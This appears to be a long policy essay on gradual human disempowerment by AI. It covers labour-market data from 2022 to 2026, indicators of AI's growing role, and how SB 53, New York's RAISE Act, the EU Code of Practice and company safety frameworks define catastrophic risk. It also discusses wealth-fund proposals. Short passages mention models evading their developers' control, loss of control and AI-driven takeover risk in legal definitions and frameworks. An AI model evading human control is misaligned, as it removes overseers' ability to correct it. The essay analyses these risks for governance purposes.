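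The argument works only if jobs are lost quickly. When the losses are slow, some workers find other jobs, governments placate the rest with small concessions, and people blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that supporters of a ban might have to favour faster automation in the short run and oppose policies that cushion it, including universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They admit that this is ethically dubious but consider it less so than allowing accidents to happen, because people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines.

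A ban could mean that mass job loss lowers the total risk instead of raising it. In the invented example above, suppose that mass job loss still makes pandemics and nuclear war a quarter more likely, but leads to restrictions that make an AI takeover a quarter less likely. The takeover risk falls from 8 to 6 per cent and the total from 11.7 to 10.7 per cent. Everyone else would then be safer as a result of harm to the people who lost their jobs.

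Surveys give this hope mixed support. Borwein and colleagues found that people who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to favour taxing and regulating it, and that regulation was among the most popular policies in every group. In the British and American experiments, the same expectation made people less willing to engage politically with AI. Both findings could be true, since choosing regulation from a list takes far less effort than campaigning for it. A ban needs campaigners, so the experiments are more worrying for Sterri and Skjelbred. However, workers who have lost their jobs and have a union to organise them may behave very differently from experiment participants who have read a paragraph about the future.

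AI has also divided voters less than many people expected. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why it had not become strongly polarising. The lack of strong division could help a ban by making it easier for politicians to build a majority across parties. It also suggests that most voters do not yet care enough about AI for it to decide how they vote.

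Another difficulty is that AI could become dangerous before it has replaced enough workers to provoke a revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that training advanced AI is so expensive that companies can keep their investors only by selling products that automate work. This is only partly convincing, because a company can earn a great deal from AI that assists employees without replacing them, and investors may pay for years of research in the hope of later profits.

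Even a successful movement might ban only the use of AI, and not its development. Workers have an obvious interest in stopping companies from using AI, but a takeover depends on what developers build. Research could continue under such a ban until it collapsed, and companies might then deploy far more powerful systems all at once. Sterri and Skjelbred also worry that a labour movement might turn against alignment research, for fear that it would lead to advanced AI that takes people's jobs.

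This strategy also raises a problem of honesty. Workers would have little reason to trust campaigners who had done nothing to save their jobs, so Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some people in AI safety could speed up automation while others organise resistance to it. They acknowledge that the plan might backfire if the public found out. Campaigners could avoid this problem by openly opposing rapid automation from the start. They might then win less support for a ban, but they would not have to make the other catastrophes more likely in order to get it.

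## The labour market from 2022 to 2026

Mass job loss has not happened in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. According to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, almost the same as in December 2021, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If people have begun to lose their place in the economy, the loss is at an early stage or hard to see in the unemployment rate.

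### Jobs and pay

The table compares the main American figures with their levels in December 2021. The employment rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job, and the participation rate also includes people looking for one.

| | December 2021 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.0% (November) |
| Employment rate | 59.5% | 59.3% (October) |
| Participation rate | 61.9% | 61.8% (November) |
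| Average hourly pay, in 1982–84 dollars | $11.18 | $11.26 (October) |

The October employment rate comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The difference between this rate and the 2021 rate is too small to mean much. According to Glassdoor's *February jobs report* (2026), new population estimates alone lowered the measured employment rate by 0.5 percentage points at the start of 2026. The rate was higher before the pandemic, at 61.1 per cent in February 2020, but the population has since aged and more people have retired.

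Hiring is weak, though. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and that the government lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000. The November figure alone is weak evidence of a fall, because the Bureau treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it exceeds about 122,000. Monthly job gains averaged 47,000 over three months. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that this is enough to keep unemployment steady when net immigration adds almost no one to the workforce. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

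Unemployment fell in November because the labour force shrank by 178,000. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so a country could lose many jobs while its unemployment rate stayed low. In October, 6.0 million Americans outside the labour force wanted a job. The employment rate is therefore the safer figure to watch.

If AI were replacing people on a large scale, office workers would probably be among the first to suffer, and so far most of them have not. Unemployment among people with a degree was 2.6 per cent in October. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had added 269,000 jobs in a year. The information sector, which includes software publishing and film, lost about 33,000 jobs in the three months to October, but it is a much smaller sector.

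Pay has done worse than employment. Hourly pay has risen by 0.7 per cent after inflation in almost five years, based on the 2021 figure in the table, which comes from YCharts' *US Real Average Hourly Earnings*. Most of the fall came early, as inflation pushed real hourly pay down to $10.92 by June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Pay then slowly recovered. It slipped again in 2026, and in September it was 0.5 per cent lower than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026).

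An average can also hide job losses. A firm that employs five clerks at $20 an hour and five managers at $60 pays $40 on average. If it replaces the clerks with software, the average rises to $60, although nobody has had a raise and half the staff have lost their jobs.

Unemployment in the euro area fell from 7.0 per cent in December 2021 to 6.4 per cent in October 2025, according to Eurostat. In the United Kingdom it rose from 4.1 per cent at the end of 2021 to 5.1 per cent in the three months to October 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics. British employers had faced a higher payroll tax and minimum wage since April 2025. Companies in both places could buy the same AI systems, so AI is unlikely to explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions.

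### The falling labour share

The labour share is the only headline figure that has clearly moved in the direction expected if the argument is right. It was 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026), and 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. In December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figure for the third quarter of 2026 from 53.0 to 52.7 per cent, a new record low.

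On a broader measure that includes government and non-profit bodies, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). According to the same article, 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

AI probably caused little of the long decline in the labour share, which fell steeply in the 2000s and again after the pandemic. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) compared the recent fall with earlier ones and found that the share has responded to booms and slumps much as it used to, and that shifts in activity between parts of the economy have contributed about as much as before. GDN Online lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the older causes. Gregory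 Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the recent fall largely predate the AI boom, though he also warned that the share could fall below 50 per cent. By contrast, Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, credits AI with at least part of the rise in productivity.

The past year's figures support Daco more than Scheid. The labour share falls when productivity and prices together grow faster than pay. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay and benefits rose by 4.2 per cent and output per hour by 2.4 per cent, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose by 1.8 per cent. For the labour share to still drop from 53.8 to 52.7 per cent, companies' prices must have risen by roughly 4 per cent. Inflation therefore accounts for a lot of the drop, and Daco attributes much of that inflation to oil.

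Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but still close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. In the latest quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, with no increase in hours worked. If that continued for several years, it would be hard to explain without AI. In the spring, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, saw a similar pattern of rising output on nearly flat hours and offered three possible causes: greater efficiency, workers moving to jobs that suit them better, and early effects of AI.

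Some of the income that workers no longer receive goes to homeowners rather than companies. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, by ITIF, a think tank that favours technological innovation, points out that national accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would earn by letting their homes. Rental income grew by 92 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68 per cent. This is a fair objection to the 49.6 per cent figure, but a weaker one to the Bureau's 52.7 per cent, which excludes households. Outside the household sector, the gains went largely to companies, and profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7 per cent in a year.

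### Young workers in exposed occupations

National totals could easily miss an effect confined to a few occupations or one age group. The best-known evidence of such an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records of millions of American workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, with software developers and customer service staff near the top and nursing aides near the bottom. It then compares how employment had changed since late 2022 for people of different ages.

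Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed ones, or by 16 per cent in the paper's November 2025 version. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay barely changed, so employers had adjusted by hiring fewer young people. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and were absent where people mostly use it as a helper.

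A relative fall of 16 per cent can reflect a much smaller loss of jobs. It would result, for example, if firms cut exposed junior jobs by 6 per cent while adding 12 per cent to other junior jobs. Even an absolute loss of 16 per cent would come to only 320,000 jobs, or 0.2 per cent of all employment, if 2 million young Americans worked in the most exposed occupations. The government's household survey, the source of the unemployment rate, can reliably detect only monthly changes in employment larger than about 650,000.

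Studies of wider groups of workers found almost no effect. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3 per cent of their time, but neither their earnings nor their hours had changed, and the study could rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. In the United States, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found that the mix of occupations was shifting only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT was released.

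These results can all be true, because a survey of people in work leaves out graduates who were never hired, and losing a few hundred thousand junior posts hardly changes a whole country's occupational mix. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, and Danish workers may have had more say in how employers introduced the new tools. A more serious limitation is that none of the three studies covers the much more capable systems of 2026, since the Danish surveys ended in 2024 and the American payroll data in 2025.

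### Interest rates and past over-hiring

Young software developers would probably have struggled after 2022 even without AI. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5 per cent in July 2023, which hit technology companies especially hard because many relied on cheap borrowing to grow. Those companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were now overstaffed. An overstaffed company can save money without dismissing anyone if it stops recruiting, which mostly affects young people. A change in American tax law in 2022 made matters worse by forcing companies to spread deductions for software development over several years. Advertisements for software jobs were already falling before ChatGPT came out.

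Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to rule out these explanations. They compared exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, so a shock that affected all of a firm's hiring equally would cancel out. They got similar results when they left out technology companies, and when they left out jobs people can do from home. These checks address most of the over-hiring explanation, but they address interest rates less well, because a firm short of money might keep hiring warehouse staff, whom it needs this week, and put off hiring trainee analysts, who will take two years to become useful.

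The explanations make different predictions. The effect of over-hiring should fade as staff leave, and the effect of interest rates should shrink when borrowing gets cheaper. If AI is responsible, the gap should keep widening as the systems improve, and should spread to older workers and to occupations that earlier systems could not handle. Payroll data for 2026 and 2027 should resolve much of the disagreement.

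If AI is the cause, the small numbers would also understate the long-term effect, because firms get experienced workers by training inexperienced ones. An employer who stops hiring juniors today will have fewer experienced people to promote in ten years, and more reason to automate senior jobs too. This resembles the cycle of falling investment in skills that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### From doing the work to supervising it

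People can keep their jobs and still make fewer decisions. A working group on generative AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries and published its findings in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that where companies had introduced AI, employees spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The group found no consistent change in how much skill the jobs required.

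Twenty-odd companies cannot represent an economy, and those that let researchers in may be the ones whose staff had least to fear. Still, the finding fits the national figures, which show steady employment even as AI spreads. It does not show how much control the supervisors have. If ten insurance clerks each used to settle 40 claims a day, and one of them now checks the 400 decisions an AI system makes, she has 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Official statistics would still record her as an employed insurance clerk.

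EconoTimes also describes an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people repeatedly asked to approve a system's actions may stop paying attention, and that long use of automation may weaken the skills needed to supervise it. The insurance clerk can catch a bad decision because she spent years settling claims herself, but her successor may never have done so. Supervision that begins as real control could therefore become a formality without any change in job titles.

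### What AI can do and what employers let it do

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its measured effect on employment. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI systems on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index was introduced, the best system met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

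The index leaves out physical work, as well as projects that require teamwork or talking to the client. These make up much of what employees do. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two reached the level of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre. When staff graded the results against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered.

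Even AI developers still involve people in most of their own work. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The other 12 per cent needed no human involvement, which is already a large amount of work at a company of that size.

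Freelancers will not necessarily lose 41 per cent of their work to AI with a 41 per cent success rate, because somebody has to check the result. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and a client can have an AI system attempt it first for $120, most of which is the cost of the client's own time in checking. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the client would spend $705 on average, which is more than the freelancer's fee. At 41.3 per cent, the average would be about $472. The client breaks even at a success rate of 20 per cent.

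In this example, freelancers notice nothing while the success rate climbs from zero to 20 per cent. Then clients start trying AI first, and a fifth of the projects disappear almost at once. In practice the drop would be more gradual, because clients differ in how much their time is worth and how much risk they tolerate. Freelancers could also cut their prices. But the example shows why steady employment from 2022 to 2026 is poor evidence about the next four years.

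### Which indicators exist

The usual labour statistics show only indirectly whether people have any influence. As direct measures, Kulveit and colleagues propose AI's share of economic output, its role in major company decisions, how much culture it produces, and its use in making policy and law. EconoTimes notes that they do not say how high a reading should be before anyone acts. The danger readings in the table are rough, untested judgements based on the mechanisms in the argument.

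| Indicator | Does anyone measure it? | A reading that would suggest danger |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Yes, every quarter | Falls by several points a year while output grows |
| Employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 | Yes, every month | Keeps falling during a boom |
| AI's share of economic output | Only in part, through AI companies' sales and investment | AI systems earn more than all human workers together |
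| Major company decisions made by AI | Individual companies, for some tasks | Managers hardly ever change what AI proposes and miss obvious mistakes in it |
| Culture produced by AI | Individual platforms, each in its own way | Most of what people choose to read and watch, and not merely most of what exists |
| AI in policy and law | Not systematically | Officials cannot explain or amend their own rules without AI |

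AI's share of output is hard to measure because national accounts divide income between labour and capital and count whatever AI earns as part of capital. If a law firm that pays its paralegals $10 million a year replaced them with a $1 million AI subscription, the AI company's sales would rise by $1 million and the law firm's profit by $9 million. An estimate based on AI companies' sales would capture only a tenth of the work AI had taken over. If competition then forced the law firm to pass its savings on to clients, the $9 million would no longer appear in its profits either. To measure this work, statisticians would have to ask firms which tasks they had automated and what those tasks used to cost.

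The share of decisions made by AI is hard to measure. Nearly every large company could truthfully report that people make all its major decisions, because a person signs them. A low rate of rejected proposals could mean that managers are inattentive or that the system is good. A company could find out which by planting errors among the proposals and counting how many its managers catch, much as airport security services test their screeners with fake weapons. If managers caught a smaller share each year, that would be a clear sign that human approval had become a formality.

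DeepMind's 88 per cent is a modest example of a useful figure, because it measures whether people contributed, which is more informative than whether somebody signed. If other companies published the same figure every year for purchasing, hiring and investment, outsiders could at least see how fast it was falling.

### How late a warning would come

A very fast loss of work would show up in the labour share, though with some delay. If the American share began to fall by 5 percentage points a year, or about 1.25 points a quarter, it would halve in a little over five years. One or two quarters of this would look like ordinary fluctuation, since the share dropped from 53.7 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimate about five weeks after a quarter ends, so figures showing three consecutive quarters of decline would be public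 after ten months. The share would by then have lost about 4 points, and legislatures would have more than four years before it had halved.

A slow loss is much harder to recognise. Since 2000 the share has fallen by about 0.4 points a year, for reasons mostly unrelated to AI. It would halve in about 63 years at that pace, or in 24 years at the pace of the past year. If AI gradually replaced globalisation as the main cause, the chart would look the same, so researchers would have to work out the cause from data on individual firms, as Brynjolfsson and his co-authors did.

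Wages might give even less notice, since in Korinek and Suh's model they are still rising shortly before they collapse.

Early job statistics are also less reliable than they look. Wichita Liberty's *January 2026 Jobs Report* (2026) records that in February 2026 the US government cut its estimate of job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, so for months the published figures had shown about three times the actual growth. The same revision removed 898,000 jobs from the count for March 2025, almost a year after the fact. That error is nearly three times the number of young people's jobs in the earlier example.

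The employment of new entrants to exposed occupations is probably the earliest signal available, since firms can stop hiring long before they start dismissing people. Private payroll companies collect this data every month but have no duty to publish it. Official surveys depend on governments to run them, and the United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting the data.

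## Which harms laws and company safety rules count as catastrophic

Laws that put safety duties on AI developers apply only to certain harms, so what a company has to look for depends on how the law defines those harms. A falling labour share does not oblige any AI company to act. The clearest example is California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

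### SB 53, clause by clause

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or people lose more than $1 billion in property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

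- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Mass job loss could easily meet the threshold for deaths. If ten million people lost their jobs and one in 10,000 died as a result, for example through suicide or untreated illness, 1,000 people would die. AI would not have to be the only cause, since the act requires only a material contribution. But that contribution must come from a frontier model, which excludes jobs lost to smaller models or specialised robots.

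The money test is harder to pass because it counts only property. The act includes intangible property, but people do not normally own the wages they hope to earn next year. If lost wages counted, 20,000 workers who lost jobs paying $50,000 a year would reach the $1 billion threshold within a year. If they don't count, the total would have to come from property that people lose later, such as their homes. A separate clause excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a stock market crash like the one in the Citrini memo would not count.

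The single-incident requirement rules out a slow loss. Dismissing 20,000 people in one morning might count as an incident, but ten years of unfilled vacancies hardly would. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", which might have included selling software that replaces workers year after year, but that draft still required a dangerous capability. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that counted damage to "rights in money or property". This sounds broader than the final wording, but it would probably not have included wages that were not yet owed.

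SB 53's list of causes is the biggest obstacle to counting job loss as a catastrophic risk. Dismissing a worker is not a listed crime, and a model that does the worker's job as instructed is not evading anyone's control. A slow, lawful loss of livelihoods could therefore never qualify, even if it affected millions of people. A sudden loss would not qualify either if it were lawful and the AI followed instructions. The law counts economic damage only when it results from a listed act, such as a cyberattack that destroys a bank's records. Critch's Production Web comes closer to qualifying because its companies escape the control of their own boards, but they do so gradually.

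A developer that expected its next model to eliminate five million jobs would thus have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state, and the act's whistleblower rules would not protect an employee who told the state. The act does give labour organisations three of the 14 seats on a body that would plan a public computing cluster. But the yearly review that begins by January 2027 will consider only which models and developers the act covers, not which harms count as catastrophic.

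### New York, the European Union and the 2022 act

New York has adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced an earlier definition of harm with one that specifies a single incident. The New York State Senate's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, quotes a warning about labour market impacts, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The definition covers all of these except labour market impacts.

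The New York law is easier to widen, though. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a new state office to publish a yearly report from 2028, in which the office can recommend changes to any part of the law.

The EU's AI Act is much broader. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact must be able to spread at scale, and it can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident or a crime.

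Companies can comply by following a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes economic security and the concentration of power. These examples could cover mass job loss, although "economic security" might also mean a country's supply of energy or chips.

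The Code lists six characteristics that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. Job loss seems to have four of them, since it grows with a model's capabilities and with the number of users, can set off other dangers, and may be hard to reverse. But it is not necessarily fast, and it results from the decisions of many employers rather than a few actors. The Code also tells signatories to extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks, which matters more for jobs than for weapons.

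A company could still reasonably conclude that job loss falls outside the definition, because the risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If last year's cheaper models can already replace most call centre staff, the newest model adds little to the risk of job loss. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting ask the European Commission to apply these duties only to frontier-specific risks, and say they expected the duties to bind about 5 to 15 companies.

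Early drafts of the list of named risks also included infringements of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, objected in its comments (*EU AI Act*) that the first draft might draw resources away from risks supported by more recent evidence.

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 sets a far higher threshold. It covers events or incidents that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale, such as nuclear war, severe pandemics and threats from emerging technologies. A worldwide loss of livelihoods could set civilisation back, but a trend lasting decades does not fit easily under "events or incidents". The act defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction, so it leaves out permanent disempowerment, which Bostrom's and Ord's definitions include.

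| | Size of harm | How it must arise | Could lawful job loss qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property | A single incident involving a listed act | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | A significant impact on the EU market | From capabilities specific to the most advanced models | Possibly, but companies make the first assessment |
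| US act of 2022 | Significant harm to civilisation worldwide | Events or incidents | Possibly |

The 2022 act assigns its duties to the federal government, which is better placed than a developer to monitor the whole economy. But the act requires an assessment only every ten years, and the labour share could halve in less time than that.

### What triggers safeguards at AI companies

Many large AI companies have promised to test their models for dangers that could cause mass casualties or large financial damage, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). They have also set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger closer scrutiny and stronger safeguards.

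The 2025 safety frameworks of the three leading American developers had similar thresholds, and none included economic displacement. Anthropic's covered help with weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's covered weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and signs of misalignment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has sections on cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research, which suggests that priorities have changed little since 2025.

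OpenAI's framework came closest to including job loss. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If ten million people lost jobs paying $50,000 a year, they would lose $500 billion in annual wages. But OpenAI also wanted the harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable. Job loss is rarely instantaneous, so it would have to be irremediable to qualify. Kulveit and colleagues offer less support for permanence than for any other step in their argument.

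One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic was concerned that such a model could speed up AI development, not that the researcher would lose their job. The threshold still shows that a developer can define a threshold by whether a model can do someone's job.

SB 53 may discourage companies from voluntarily adding an economic threshold. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, so a developer could be fined for breaking a promise about jobs if a court treated that promise as part of the framework.

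### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known international assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), classes loss of control as a malfunction and labour market effects as a systemic risk, meaning one that results from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society. It notes that the EU uses "systemic risk" differently.

They also describe very different worst cases. Some experts take seriously the possibility that loss of control could lead to human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. For jobs, the worst case is a large fall in wages and employment if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. The suggested responses differ too. Loss of control might require substantial preparation before there is clear evidence, whereas governments can respond to job losses by monitoring wages, hiring and the use of AI and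 adjusting as they go. This gradual approach works if job losses are gradual and governments keep the power to respond, but proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument dispute that both conditions will hold.

Gradual disempowerment falls between the two categories. The chapter on loss of control covers AI systems that actively undermine human control. A footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for important decisions, and refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy, which covers similar scenarios only in part. Duvenaud, Douglas, Davidson and Kasirzadeh were all members of the writing group, so the group probably knew the argument when it made this omission.

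### Arguments for and against an economic threshold

Lawmakers have good practical reasons to base safety laws on incidents. After a cyberattack, investigators can often establish which model was involved and who built it. Job losses are much harder to trace. Suppose a bank cuts 1,000 jobs during a recession, after moving some work abroad and buying software that runs on two companies' models. No auditor could determine how many of those jobs each developer eliminated.

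Replacing labour is also part of what AI companies sell. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A developer loses almost no customers by blocking help with nerve gas, but blocking help with bookkeeping makes its product worse. Bengio and colleagues note that the productivity gains and the risks to workers often come from the same uses. They add that it is often hard to predict whether a system will displace workers or help them, and that tests of AI on real work may not reliably predict its effect on employment.

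AI safety law leaves out job loss, but other institutions track it. Statistical offices count jobs every month, and the US Federal Reserve has a legal duty to pursue maximum employment. But these bodies mostly see losses after they happen, and they have no authority over AI developers, who learn much earlier what their next model can do. Regulators also can't be relied on to look ahead without being told to. The experts who drafted the EU Code complained that at the EU's AI Office it is "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they mean for the office.

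The difficulty of assigning blame for job losses is a strong objection to fining developers for them, but a weak objection to making developers disclose what they know. Banks report their debts to regulators even though no single bank causes a financial crisis. A law could require developers to test new models on paid work, as the Remote Labor Index does, and notify the labour ministry when a model passes a set score. Forecasts based on the score would be rough, but the ministry would have some warning before employers started using the model.

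Such a threshold could not trigger the usual safeguards. If a model gets a dangerous score on biology, the company can filter what the model tells people, but it has no comparable filter for unemployment. Governments would have to respond instead, for example with payments that start automatically when enough people lose their jobs.

In November 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI. It would not set a level of job loss at which anyone had to act. New York's legislators rewrote their definition of catastrophic risk in 2026 without adding an economic trigger. The EU Code's drafters have recommended reviewing it about every two years, so the first review would be due around July 2027. New York's new office can propose changes to the RAISE Act from January 2028.

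## Dividends and capital ownership in place of wages

If machines did all the paid work, they would still produce income. People could live on that income if they owned the machines, or if a government taxed the owners and paid everyone else. This is the most common answer to the fear that full automation would ruin people, and it deals with their poverty much better than with their loss of influence.

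### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests around the world. The fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, or about $110,000 for each of the state's 740,000 people. That year's dividend was $1,000 per person, for adults and children alike.

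The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had looked similar before 1982. They found that the dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that people spent the money locally, which created work for others. The finding is some evidence against the fear that payments make people idle, but a dividend of one or two thousand dollars is far too small to show how people would live, or how a government would treat them, if they had no other income.

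Alaska law sets a formula for the Permanent Fund dividend, based on the fund's earnings. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend, which cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, which the legislature has to approve each year like any other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full payment, but in every year from 2016 to 2025 the state paid less than the formula required. Although nearly every voter received the dividend, the state, which has no income tax, used part of the money for schools and other services instead.

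### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in a 2020 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Under the clause, an AI company would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits for the good of humanity if those profits ever became extremely large, for example more than 1 per cent of world output. Companies might agree because the promise costs almost nothing while such profits look unlikely.

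The threshold would now be over $1 trillion a year. Saudi Aramco's profit of $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest in corporate history, was about 0.16 per cent of world output. If the threshold were $1 trillion, a company that earned $2 trillion and owed a fifth of everything above the threshold would pay $200 billion, or about $24 for each person on Earth.

A high threshold would also miss profits spread across several companies. Ten companies that each earned 0.9 per cent of world output would together earn 9 per cent and owe nothing under a simple 1 per cent rule. The clause would bind only the companies that signed it, so a rival that had not signed could spend the money a signatory would owe on growing faster.

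### Sanders's AI wealth fund

The most developed proposal of 2026 would give the public part ownership of AI companies. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give Americans half of the country's largest AI companies, according to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that every AI company with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in its own shares to a fund that could not sell them. Each year Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the shares' average market value on payments to the public and on services such as housing and health care.

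Roll Call gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress, but others have supported the general idea. President Trump has spoken of giving "pieces" of AI companies to the public, and OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably require long-term income support, possibly funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

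Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,020 for each of about 343 million Americans. That matches Sanders's estimate of about $1,000 but leaves almost nothing for housing or health care. According to Gizmodo, Sanders told reporters that the payment would probably rise as AI prospers. The table shows the payment after inflation if the value of the shares grew at a steady rate and the population stayed the same.

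| Yearly growth in the fund's value | Today | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $1,020 | $1,240 | $1,520 |
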